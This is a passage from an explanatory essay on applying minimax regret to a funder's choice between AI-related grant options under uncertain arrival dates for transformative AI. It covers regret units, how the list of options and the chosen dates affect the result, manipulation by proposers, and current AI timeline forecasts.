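TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls indifference to shifts "bonus invariance", meaning that your choice should stay the same if a state of the world adds the same bonus or penalty to every option. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an early study of the axioms behind such rules, uses a version of this condition, called column linearity, to characterise minimax regret. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, find that the condition has little intuitive appeal and replace it with a more familiar axiom. A funder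 can easily defend it, though, because without it the 20-unit loss could determine the grant.

Resource regret lacks this protection, so its payoffs need a meaningful zero. Wilson (2025) explains in *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties* that plain regret needs only an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. Relative regret needs a ratio scale, such as length, where zero means none. For a grant, the zero has to be the amount of good that would happen without it.

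Suppose the funder instead counts the good done by everyone, and other people will achieve 30 units whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2070. The payoffs for 2030 become 45 for A and 36 for L, and those for 2070 become 32 and 40. The welfare regrets are still 9 for L and 8 for A. The resource regrets both fall to $20 million, because 9/45 and 8/40 are each one-fifth, so L no longer has the lower resource regret. With more than 30 units of background good, minimizing resource regret would favor A.

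Resource regret is harder to interpret when an option might do harm, because it can exceed the budget. If L's payoff for 2030 were −3, the formula would give a resource regret of $120 million on a budget of $100 million. This figure still makes sense because the funder could have saved the whole budget by doing nothing, and repairing 3 units of harm through A would cost another $20 million.

The formula fails when even the best option does harm. If the best option has a payoff of −5 and L has a payoff of −14, L's resource regret is minus $180 million, which would rank L above the best option, whose regret is zero. Adding the option of spending nothing raises the best payoff to 0, and the formula then divides by zero. Hauser and colleagues therefore offer the ratio only where the best payoff is positive in every scenario. Weber (2026), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, likewise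 assumes that some default choice always has a positive value.

Wilson studies measures that stay the same when payoffs are shifted or rescaled. One of them divides regret by the gap between the best and worst options instead of by the best payoff. With only A and L in the table, this measure is useless because whichever option is not the best is also the worst and has a regret of 100%, so the two options always tie. Adding the option of spending nothing makes the measure work. If A and L would do 5 and 14 units of harm, their regrets are 36% and 100%. If neither does harm, the worst payoff is 0 and the measure is the same as ordinary relative regret.

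Very small payoffs can distort resource regret even when they are positive. Suppose the funder adds an arrival date of 2028, for which A's payoff is 0.10 and L's is 0.01. L's resource regret for that date is $90 million, more than A's $80 million for 2070, so the rule switches to A because of a difference of only 0.09 units of good. Welfare regret avoids this problem, as it did with the earlier 2028 column.

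### Money spent on projects that failed

Resource regret depends on how an allocation compares with the alternatives, not on how much money went to failed projects. Suppose A's $100 million is split equally among ten projects. By the time AI arrives in 2030, nine have failed and the tenth has produced all 15 units. The funder has spent $90 million on failures, but its resource regret is zero because L would have done less good with the same money. Conversely, every project under L could meet its own goals, and L would still have a resource regret of $60 million if AI arrived in 2030.

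Leaving the budget in the bank always minimises the money spent on failures, because a grant that is never made cannot fail. But if the money never does any good, its payoff is 0 and its resource regret is $100 million for both dates. A funder who plans to spend the money later should enter the good it will do then as the payoff.

The difference comes from the benchmark. In Lempert and colleagues' description of regret, people in the future compare a strategy's result with what past decision makers would have chosen with perfect foresight. Those people would count the good the funder failed to do as well as the projects that went wrong. Ord warns against the fear of looking like a "chump". That fear is mostly about the failed projects, because those are the losses everyone can see.

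### Which unit to use

The case for welfare regret is that the good itself matters, so missing out on 9 units is worse than missing out on 8. Resource regret treats a saved dollar as equally valuable on both dates, but $60 million saved in 2030 could have produced 9 more units through A, while $80 million saved in 2070 could have produced only 8 more through L. A funder who would put any savings back into the best available cause should count those units, which means using welfare regret.

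Resource regret makes more sense when the savings would go somewhere unrelated to AI. A government department might return them to taxpayers, or a foundation might have to pass them to its other programmes. A dollar may then be worth about the same no matter when transformative AI arrives, in which case wasting $80 million is worse than wasting $60 million.

It also suits someone who has to account for a budget afterwards. Hauser and colleagues give the example of investment managers, whose employers judge and pay them by comparison with competitors, so they want to avoid falling far behind in any scenario. A programme officer may be in a similar position. If trustees asked how much of the money's potential the grant achieved, the officer would answer 40% in L's worst case and 20% in A's.

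Weber defends relative measures more generally by comparing them to an investment's rate of return, which allows comparisons between projects of different sizes. Net present value, the absolute equivalent, does not show how much money a project needs. But a high rate of return on a tiny investment earns very little, and resource regret has the same weakness. Weber also notes that people naturally think in relative terms: shoppers deciding whether to walk to a cheaper store care more about the percentage saved than the amount. That explains why relative regret feels natural, but it doesn't justify thinking this way, since ten dollars buys the same things whatever the shopper saved it on.

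A funder might also choose resource regret because they distrust comparisons between very different worlds. Welfare regret requires a unit of good to mean the same thing whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2070. In the base table, if good done in the 2030 case counted for just over a ninth less, L's welfare regret would fall below 8 and the rule would pick L. Forethought's guesses about the future's value differ by more than that between 2027 and 2035, so a correction of that size is possible.

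Puppe and Schlag give this distrust a formal basis. They studied problems in which the possible outcomes differ between states of the world. For example, a firm's worst result in a boom may be better than its best result in a recession. The usual axioms single out minimax regret only if the ranges of payoffs overlap, even though minimax regret compares options only within each state. Without an overlap, the same axioms also allow a rule that ignores one group of states. If every possible outcome of early arrival were worse than every possible outcome of late arrival, the funder could not use those axioms to determine how to weigh the two dates.

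Resource regret still involves a comparison between worlds, because it counts a tenth of the budget as an equal loss on either date. This is a convention, but trustees can understand and agree on it without first settling what the long-term future is worth. For a foundation that exists to do good, welfare regret should normally be the main measure, with resource regret as a check on how much the answer depends on comparing worlds. Here A leads by only one unit of welfare, and trustees who cannot defend the comparison behind that lead have a reason to prefer L.

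## Choosing which options to list

A's one-unit lead over L also depends on which other options the funder lists. If a new option becomes the best for some date, the regret of every other option rises for that date. This can change which option the rule selects, even if it doesn't select the new one.

The menu is the full list of options, which so far contains only A and L. Suppose a trustee proposes a patient fund, P, which invests the budget and gives the money away decades later. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, P has achieved nothing, so its payoff is 0. If AI arrives in 2070, the investments have had time to grow, and P's payoff is 12. The best payoff for 2070 is now 12 instead of 10, so A's regret for that date rises from 8 to 10 and L's from 0 to 2. L's largest regret is still 9, for 2030, which is now lower than A's, so the rule now picks L.

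Another trustee then proposes a crash AI programme, Q, which spends everything on work that helps only if AI arrives very soon. Its payoffs are 18 for 2030 and 0 for 2070. L's regret for 2030 rises from 9 to 12. A's regret for 2030 rises from 0 to 3, but its largest regret is still 10, for 2070, so the rule switches back to A.

| Menu | A's largest regret | L's largest regret | P's largest regret | Q's largest regret | Choice |
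|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, L | 8 | 9 | – | – | A |
| A, L, P | 10 | 9 | 15 | – | L |
| A, L, Q | 8 | 12 | – | 10 | A |
| A, L, P, Q | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12 | A |

With the payoffs listed, the rule never picks P or Q, and the payoffs of A and L stay the same throughout. P's payoffs are as invented as the others, but any 2070 payoff for P between 11 and 25 would move the grant from A to L. Below 11, the grant stays with A because A's largest regret is under 9, and above 25 the rule picks P.

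Under resource regret, L ranks first on all four menus, so these additions don't change the result. L's largest regret is $60 million or $67 million, depending on the menu, while A's is $80 million or $83 million. Resource regret still depends on the menu, though, and L stays first here only because it starts with a larger advantage. On the full menu, A would rank above L if Q's payoff for 2030 were above 36.

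Halpern and Leung (2018) give a similar example in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls downstairs and may have broken one cake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Carrying on gains 10,000 units in the first case and loses 10,000 in the second. Going back for new cakes gains nothing in either case. Opening the box to check uses up 4,999 units, which leaves a gain of 5,001 in the first case and a loss of 4,999 in the second. Checking has a largest regret of 4,999, against 10,000 for the other two, so it is the minimax regret choice. Adding a gamble with twice the gains and losses of carrying on raises the largest regret of checking to 14,999. Carrying on still has a largest regret of 10,000, so it becomes the minimax regret choice.

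### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

People usually expect that their choice between two options won't depend on a third option they reject. Decision theorists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives. Choosing by expected payoff satisfies it. At even odds, A is worth 8.5 and L is worth 8, whether or not P is listed. Maximin also satisfies it, because P doesn't change the smallest payoff of A or L.

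The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised rules that break this principle in a 1954 article, *Rational Selection of Decision Functions*. Milnor's study, which first appeared in 1951 and was published in a book in 1954, lists the principle as an axiom called "row adjunction", since adding an option adds a row to the table. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz took axioms from a discussion paper that Chernoff wrote before his 1954 article and used them for a different rule.

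Chernoff objected, as Hayashi (2008) explains in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, that the final choice can depend on the order in which someone eliminates the alternatives. Suppose the trustees consider A, L and P. They pick L if they decide in one meeting, but they pick A if they first drop P, the weakest candidate, and then choose between A and L at the next meeting.

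Hayashi shows that this can also defeat a single person's plans. A funder who wants L might turn down P this year, expecting to fund L next year. But next year's menu contains only A and L, and the rule picks A. New information can add to the problem. In one of Hayashi's examples, an investor can sell a stock now for a gain of 0 or hold it for up to two periods. Minimax regret recommends holding it, then selling if the price falls in the first period. Once the price has fallen, selling loses 7, while holding on either gains 4 or loses 16. The investor can no longer sell at the original price, so the largest regret is 11 for selling and 9 for holding. The rule now recommends holding, contrary to the plan.

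If the investor still counted the lost chance to sell at the start, the largest regret of holding would be 16 and the investor would sell as planned. Similarly, trustees who kept P's payoffs in the table after rejecting P would still pick L. But they would be judging A and L against an option they can no longer choose. Hayashi's model rules this out by assuming that people consider only the options still open to them. Hayashi proves that, under this assumption, choices can be fully consistent over time only if they don't depend on the menu.

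### The case for letting the menu matter

Defenders of the rule reply that regret depends partly on what else the funder could have done. Hayashi argues that an act is right or wrong for a given state only compared with the other available acts, and that nobody needs to worry about not choosing something that was never available. If AI arrives in 2070, a funder who picked A gives up 8 units if P was unavailable and 10 if it was available, so picking A is a bigger mistake when P is an option.

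For example, suppose a funder is choosing the size of a programme that, at full size, gains 9 units if things go well and loses 1 if they go badly. Under maximin, the funder doesn't run it at all, to avoid losing 1. Under minimax regret, the funder runs it at 90% of full size, where the regret is 0.9 in either case. If the maximum size then doubles, the size chosen under minimax regret doubles too. A rule unaffected by which other options are listed would keep any size it had chosen below the old maximum, even though the funder would now miss a much larger gain if things went well.

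This defence works well for someone who will have to answer for missed opportunities, but it is weaker for a funder who turned to regret only because nobody could agree on the odds. Adding P to the list provides no evidence about when AI will arrive, and it doesn't change how much good A and L do. If P's high payoff is evidence of something else, such as how much good money can do in later decades, the funder should correct the payoffs of A and L directly instead of relying on the regrets to do so.

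The rule does satisfy Milnor's weaker version of the principle, "special row adjunction", under which adding an option that is never the sole best choice for any date can't change how the existing options rank against each other. Puppe and Schlag use both versions in their study of three rules that share six other axioms.

| Rule | New options that must not change the existing ranking |
|---|---|
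| Maximin | All of them |
| Minimax regret | Any that are never the only best option for a date |
| Maximin joy | Any that are never the only worst option for a date |

Maximin joy compares each option's payoff with the worst payoff available for the same arrival date, and picks the option whose smallest advantage is largest. The three rules also differ in how they treat unavoidable risks, but much of the difference between them is about which options added to the list should affect the choice.

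Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses menu dependence to define ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person can't express as definite probabilities. Under this definition, a person perceives ambiguity if their choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye's axioms for minimax regret include Milnor's restriction and another for cases without uncertainty. If the amount of good each option does doesn't depend on when AI arrives, adding a new option can't change the funder's choice unless the funder picks the new option.

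### Why other regret rules have the same problem

Minimax regret depends only on each option's largest regret, so a less extreme rule might be less sensitive to which options are listed. Hayashi (2008) describes a smooth version in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*. This rule raises each regret to a power α, weights the results by probability and picks the option with the lowest total. If α is 1, this is the same as maximising expected payoff. As α grows, the choice approaches minimax regret.

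With even odds and an α of 2, A scores 32 and L scores 40.5 when they are the only options, so A wins with the lower score. Adding P raises A's score to 50 and L's to only 42.5, so L wins. If α is 1 instead, A scores 4 and L scores 4.5 without P, and they score 5 and 5.5 with it. A wins by half a unit in both cases.

Anderson and Zachary prove that this pattern is general. Suppose a rule ranks at least three options by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls when a regret rises. If the rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

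The proof changes the payoff of an option other than the two the funder is comparing. Raising P's payoff for 2070 from 12 to 13 adds one unit to the regrets of both A and L for that date. Independence requires the ranking of A and L to stay the same after every such change, however large. This is possible only if a unit of regret for one date is always worth the same number of units for another. These fixed exchange rates, scaled to add up to one, are probabilities. A funder who wants to use regrets in this way must therefore accept either menu dependence or a set of probabilities. Maximin avoids both, but it has the problems described earlier.

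### How a proposer could exploit the rule

Anderson and Zachary also prove that adding one suitable option can make any existing option win, as long as the existing option is strictly better than all the others in some scenario. A meets this condition in 2030, and L meets it in 2070. To help L, the added option has to beat L by a wide margin in 2070 and do very badly in 2030. A then falls even further behind the added option in 2070 than L does, and the added option can't win because it does so badly in 2030.

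The theorem is correct, but the formula in its proof can make the margin too small. Suppose the favoured option has payoffs of 0 and 10, and its rival has payoffs of 20 and 9.9. The formula adds an option with payoffs of 0 and 20. The favoured option's largest regret is then 20 and the rival's is 10.1, so the rival still wins. Adding an option with payoffs of −20 and 35 instead would make the favoured option win.

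An organisation that hopes to receive the grant for L could therefore submit P as well. P might be a sensible proposal, honestly described. But the organisation could also exaggerate P's benefits with little risk, because P wouldn't be funded and nobody would find out what it achieves. The main danger would be claiming more than 25 units for 2070, which would accidentally win the grant for P. A's supporters could respond by submitting Q.

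Real planners face this risk when firms compete for projects. National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret to help decide each year which network improvements to start. Anderson and Zachary show that a project the planner rejects can determine whether another goes ahead, even when the projects don't affect each other and their benefits add up. Here is their example, with costs turned into gains.

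| Project | Gain in scenario 1 | Gain in scenario 2 | Gain in scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

The planner can fund any combination of the listed options. When X, Y and Z are all listed, a planner using minimax regret funds only Y, which has a largest regret of 2. Funding X and Y together has a largest regret of 3, because they gain only 1 in scenario 3, where Y and Z together would have gained 4. If Z withdraws, the highest possible gain in scenario 3 is 2, from funding Y alone. The largest regret of funding X and Y then falls to 1, so the planner funds both. Z's sponsor can therefore prevent X from being funded just by applying.

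Assessing each project separately doesn't solve the problem. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, two identical projects each cost 3 units in one scenario and save 4 in the other. Each looks worthwhile alone, since the largest regret is 3 for funding it and 4 for refusing. But when the planner considers both together, the largest regret is 8 for funding neither, 4 for funding one and 6 for funding both, so a planner following the rule funds only one.

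Comparing options in pairs can even lead the funder to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Such a cycle needs at least three possible dates, because with two, each pairwise choice goes to the option with the larger total payoff. The following invented case shows a cycle with three dates.

| Option | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2050 | Payoff, 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 1 | 3 | 0 |
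| H | 3 | 0 | 1 |

When the trustees compare the options in pairs, F beats G, G beats H, and H beats F. In each pair, the winner's largest regret is 2 and the loser's is 3. If the trustees compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the grant. When the trustees compare all three at once, the options tie.

### Median regret

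Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners who worry about manipulation could measure each option against the median payoff on the menu instead of the best. An extreme claim affects the median much less, and their theorem about making an option win doesn't hold for this version of the rule.

Using the median still doesn't stop the funder's choice in the example from switching as it did before. With A, L and P on the menu, the median payoffs are 6 for 2030 and 10 for 2070, the same as L's payoffs. L's largest median regret is therefore 0, against 8 for A and 6 for P, so L wins. With only A and L on the menu, or with all four options, A wins. But P's sponsor now gains nothing by exaggerating, because claiming 1,000 units for 2070 instead of 12 would leave the median at 10.

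Median regret also lets an option's supporters cheat by submitting it twice. If L's supporters do this, the medians are again 6 and 10, and L wins even without P. Duplicates don't change the result under ordinary minimax regret, because a copy is never the only best option.

Median regret also has a weakness with independent projects like X, Y and Z. If the projects' benefits are additive, the median result across all combinations equals the mean, so using the median is no better. Anderson and Zachary describe a case in which the rule funds nothing if Z is on the menu, and both X and Y if it isn't. Median regret is most useful for a long list of distinct proposals, when the funder's main worry is inflated claims. On a list of three or four, one extra entry can change the median substantially.

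### Drawing up the menu

No adjustment to the rule removes the problem, so the funder has to choose the list carefully. Halpern and Leung define the menu as the set of feasible acts, and a funder should apply that test strictly. P belongs on the list only if the foundation can legally hold the money for decades and its trustees would be willing to do so. Q belongs only if someone could spend $100 million well before 2030, which is doubtful given how long it takes to set up organisations and train researchers. If P is feasible and Q isn't, the rule picks L. If P isn't feasible, the rule picks A, whether or not Q is. A good check is whether the trustees would fund the option if it won.

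The funder should settle the list before anyone estimates payoffs. Once the scores for A and L are known, anyone can see that adding an option with a payoff above 11 for 2070 might change the choice to L. A closing date and a written reason for each entry make it harder to add an option for that purpose. But the funder shouldn't refuse a much better idea because it arrives late. If P could achieve 30 units in 2070, leaving it out might do more harm than any distortion from including it. The funder can add it and publish the result both with and without it.

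Causes should also be listed at the same level of detail. Suppose L's budget is split equally between a faster programme, which would have payoffs of 8 and 7 if it received all the money, and a slower one, which would have payoffs of 4 and 13. These average to L's payoffs of 6 and 10. If the funder lists the two programmes separately but leaves A whole, the largest regrets are 11 for A, 7 for the faster programme and 11 for the slower one, so the faster programme gets the money.

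A can be split in the same way, into urgent research with payoffs of 22 and 0, and training with payoffs of 8 and 4. The largest regret is then 13 for urgent research, 14 for training, 14 for the faster part of L and 18 for the slower part. Urgent research has the smallest of these, so it gets the money. Dividing only one cause gives it more chances to supply a balanced option and to raise the best payoff against which the other cause's regret is measured. The person drawing up the list may do this unintentionally because they know one field better than the other.

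If a new option doesn't raise the highest payoff for any date, the existing options keep their regrets and ranking, and the funder only has to check whether the new option beats them. For example, adding the option of doing nothing doesn't change the existing regrets or ranking as long as the best payoff for each date is positive. If a new option does raise the highest payoff for some date, the funder needs to recalculate every regret for that date and see whether the ranking changes.

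A choice that wins on every plausible menu is much easier to defend. Here A wins on three of the four menus in the first table, but that count is weak evidence for A, because anyone could invent more menus on which L wins. The trustees would learn more from knowing that the choice between A and L depends on whether a patient fund and a crash programme are realistic.

### "No regret" policies

People who debate AI policy often recommend "no regret" measures, but they usually mean something looser than zero regret in the table. In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) uses the phrase for measures that would help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. Examples include independent testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity generation, and stronger security at leading AI companies.

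An option has zero regret for every arrival date only if no other listed option would do more good on any of those dates. Being useful on every date is a much weaker condition. Suppose a policy has a payoff of 5 whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2070. Its regrets against A and L are 10 and 5, so its largest regret is higher than the largest regret of either A or L.

Both uses of the phrase make sense once it is clear which options are being compared. A policy that does 5 units of good on either date has no regret if the only alternative is doing nothing, but it has a lot of regret if the same money or political attention could go to A or L. A policy can also lose the label when options are added. The earlier version of L that built institutions had payoffs of 16 and 10 and beat A on both dates, but adding P would give it a regret of 2 for 2070.

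Clark considers the "no regret" measures useful, but says they would "almost certainly" fall short of what was needed if powerful systems arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027. By contrast, "regretful actions" might help a great deal on very short timelines but do harm on longer ones. For instance, extreme security at AI companies could slow progress and make work there so unpleasant that the companies later abandoned the security measures. Compulsory testing by outsiders before each release might provoke a similar backlash, and loud warnings about a specific misuse could make policymakers less willing to listen if the misuse never happened.

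These are claims about harm compared with doing nothing, so in a regret table they would appear first as low or negative payoffs for the later dates. A "regretful" action could still be the minimax-regret choice. Suppose strict security rules have payoffs of 20 for 2030 and −1 for 2070, and the only alternative is a mild policy with a payoff of 5 for either date. The largest regret is 6 for the strict rules and 15 for the mild policy.

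Some advocates aim instead to keep later choices open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, have so far concentrated on policies that preserve options, prepare for a fast response or improve public understanding of AI. The payoff of such a policy depends on what people do with the time and information it gives them. If governments would probably ignore an early warning in 2030, the cell for that date should reflect this, even if the policy costs almost nothing.

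## Choosing the arrival dates and how finely to divide them

A funder also has to choose the arrival dates, and minimax regret is as sensitive to them as to the menu. Only dates in the table can affect the decision, and they all count equally, however unlikely they are. The base table's 2030 and 2070 are therefore a good choice only if they cover most of the range that informed forecasters consider realistic.

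### Current forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI often disagree because they are about different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, gives an extreme example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put such machines to work. This 69-year gap is much longer than the 40 years between the two columns of the base table.

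Some of the earliest current arrival dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

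These dates rest mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. At that point Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The group wrote the November update quickly and warns of possible modelling errors. Its simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

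Broader panels expect a later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

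Multiplying the experts' figures gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, leaving 20% for the rest of the century and 20% for later or never. These results are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

Ord forecasts transformative AI itself, as defined at the start. In the Forethought essay, Ord gives a median of 2038 and about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years runs from 2029 to 2126, counted from 2026.

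| Forecast | Event | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 | About 40% by 2050 | About 20% after 2100 or never |
| Ord | AI that doubles the pace of science and technology | 10% by 2029 | 50% by 2038 | 10% after 2126 |

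The base table's dates don't cover the full range of these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues think AI could surpass the top experts two years before the table's first date, and even Ord's much wider distribution puts at least a tenth of the probability before 2030. At the other end, the median expert gives about a one in five chance that AGI won't arrive this century.

AI has recently progressed faster than most people forecast, which is a reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. In a December 2024 survey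 of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem.

However, most of these forecasts were about test scores, mathematics and company revenue. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so the record is stronger evidence for early capabilities than for early arrival. It also provides almost no evidence about the second half of the century, since 18 months of results can't test a forecast for 2070.

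### How 2070 became a reference year

Several older reports on AI risk use 2070 as a deadline rather than an arrival date. Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "by 2070" at about 5% in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith chose the year to remind readers that they or their children could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The main arguments did not depend on a particular period.

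Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 65% that it would be feasible before 2070 to build AI systems that could outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand how power works in the real world. The report also cited a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which transformative AI had more than a 65% chance of arriving by 2070.

Others then reused the 2070 date. Carlsmith says the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the report and add their own AGI forecasts. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. It put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was developed by 2070, but its questions about timing used other years, and it estimated a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100. After FTX went bankrupt, Open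 Philanthropy ran a smaller successor contest that kept both 2043 and the condition "by 2070" (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

Carlsmith's 65% is the probability that AI arrives at any time up to 2070, including around 2030. It therefore can't serve as the probability of the 2070 column, which covers only worlds where AI arrives around 2070. It also leaves about a one-in-three chance that AI arrives later or never, and nothing in this history makes 2070 a natural last column.

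### Moving and splitting columns

The simplest test of a set of dates is to list one of them twice. A second copy of the 2030 column has the same regrets as the first, so no option's largest regret changes. Milnor calls this property column duplication in an early study of decision rules. If a funder averaged the columns instead, listing 2030 twice would raise A's average payoff from 8.5 to about 10.7 and lower L's from 8 to about 7.3, without any new information about AI.

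Moving a column can change which option the rule picks. Suppose the funder moves the early date from 2030 to 2035. Forethought's essay suggests that by then different companies may lead the field, China may have pulled ahead in chips, and public opinion on AI may be very different. Some of A's work would no longer fit that world, so suppose its payoff falls from 15 to 12. L's payoff rises from 6 to 7 because three of its ten years of benefits now come before AI arrives (the earlier formula gives 7.2). L's largest regret is now 5, against 8 for A, so the rule picks L.

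A funder can also split a column. The 2070 column might stand for any arrival in the second half of the century, with payoffs averaged over that period. Suppose A would achieve 4 if AI arrived in 2055 and 0 if it arrived in 2085, while L would achieve 8 and 12. These figures average to the old payoffs of 2 and 10, but they assume that L keeps producing benefits for longer than the ten-year project described earlier. A's regret is 4 for 2055 and 12 for 2085, so its largest regret rises from 8 to 12. L's largest regret is still 9, so the rule now picks L.

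A's supporters could reply that the 2030 column needs splitting too. If AI arrives in 2028, there is little time to spend the money well, so suppose A achieves 6 and L achieves 5. If AI arrives in 2032, A's researchers are trained and working by then, so suppose A achieves 24 and L achieves 7. These payoffs also average to the old figures, 15 for A and 6 for L. But L's regret for 2032 is 17, so the rule again selects A.

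| Dates in the table | A's largest regret | L's largest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2070 | 8 | 9 | A |
| 2030 (listed twice), 2070 | 8 | 9 | A |
| 2035, 2070 | 8 | 5 | L |
| 2030, 2055, 2085 | 12 | 9 | L |
| 2028, 2032, 2070 | 8 | 17 | A |
| 2028, 2032, 2055, 2085 | 12 | 17 | A |

The splits would not affect a funder who maximised expected payoff, provided each new date got half the old column's probability. Under resource regret, L is the best option for all six sets of dates, although its largest regret rises from $60 million to $71 million when 2032 is included.

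With only two options, the rule picks the one with the bigger maximum lead, because each option's largest regret is the other's biggest lead over it on any date. In the last row of the table, A leads by 1 in 2028 and 17 in 2032, while L leads by 4 in 2055 and 12 in 2085. Only the leads in 2032 and 2085 affect the choice, so the funder could delete 2028 and 2055, or add 20 more dates with smaller leads, and still choose A.

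The most extreme date therefore isn't always the one that matters. A has its biggest lead in 2032, not 2028.

### Why splitting can't lower a maximum regret

In these examples, each split either raised an option's largest regret or left it unchanged. This is true in general. Suppose the funder replaces a date s with several dates s₁, …, sₖ, with positive weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to one. Suppose also that each option's weighted average payoff over the new dates equals its old payoff:

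u(x, s) = Σ wᵢ u(x, sᵢ)

The average regret of option x over the new dates is then:

Σ wᵢ R(x, sᵢ) = Σ wᵢ (max over z of u(z, sᵢ)) − u(x, s)

The sum on the right is the average payoff of a funder who could pick the best option for each new date. It is at least as high as the best average payoff from using one option for all the new dates, which is the old column's best payoff. The average regret of x over the new dates is therefore at least R(x, s). At least one new date must have a regret as high as the average, so the largest regret of x can't fall.

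Merging dates can hide regret. If the funder averages 2030 and 2070 into a single column, A's payoff is 8.5 and L's is 8, so A appears to have no regret, even though its largest regret is 8 when the dates are kept separate.

*On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems* (Chassein and Goerigk, 2016) gives a similar example about choosing a route. With four scenarios, the best route has a largest regret of 1. When the scenarios are averaged in pairs, a different route appears optimal with a regret of 1, but its largest regret across the original four scenarios is 4.

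They fix this by averaging the best payoffs from the original scenarios, instead of finding the best payoff after averaging. In the merged column above, the benchmark would be 12.5, the average of 15 and 10, giving A a regret of 4 and L a regret of 4.5. Chassein and Goerigk prove that if a planner merges scenarios in pairs and uses this benchmark, the chosen option's largest regret is at most twice the lowest achievable. In the example, the funder would still pick A, as in the original table, but A's regret of 4 in the merged column is half its true largest regret.

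They also tested merging on 1,000 random route problems with 16 scenarios each, using worst cost instead of regret. The losses were far smaller than the theoretical limit, and merging similar scenarios worked better than merging neighbours on the list. For a funder, this suggests combining dates on which the options have similar payoffs. By that standard, 2028 and 2032 should stay separate despite being only four years apart, because A's lead is 1 in 2028 and 17 in 2032.

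But finer division also has a drawback, because every payoff is an estimate and the rule uses only the largest regret. Suppose A's true lead is 9 throughout the early period, and each estimate of it is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. With one early column, the funder has a 50% chance of estimating the lead at 12. With four columns and independent errors, the chance that at least one estimate is 12 is about 94%. So dividing the early period into four while leaving the late period whole would tend to favour A, even if the funder made every estimate honestly.

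The funder should apply the same test to both periods. A column needs splitting if the lead changes a lot within it and the funder can explain why, as with the time needed to train researchers before 2032. If two neighbouring dates differ only because someone guessed slightly different numbers, one column is enough.

### When a date in the middle matters

Dates in the middle rarely affect a choice between A and L, because A's lead is largest when AI arrives fairly soon and L's is largest when it arrives late. But they can matter a lot if the menu includes an option that works best at those dates.

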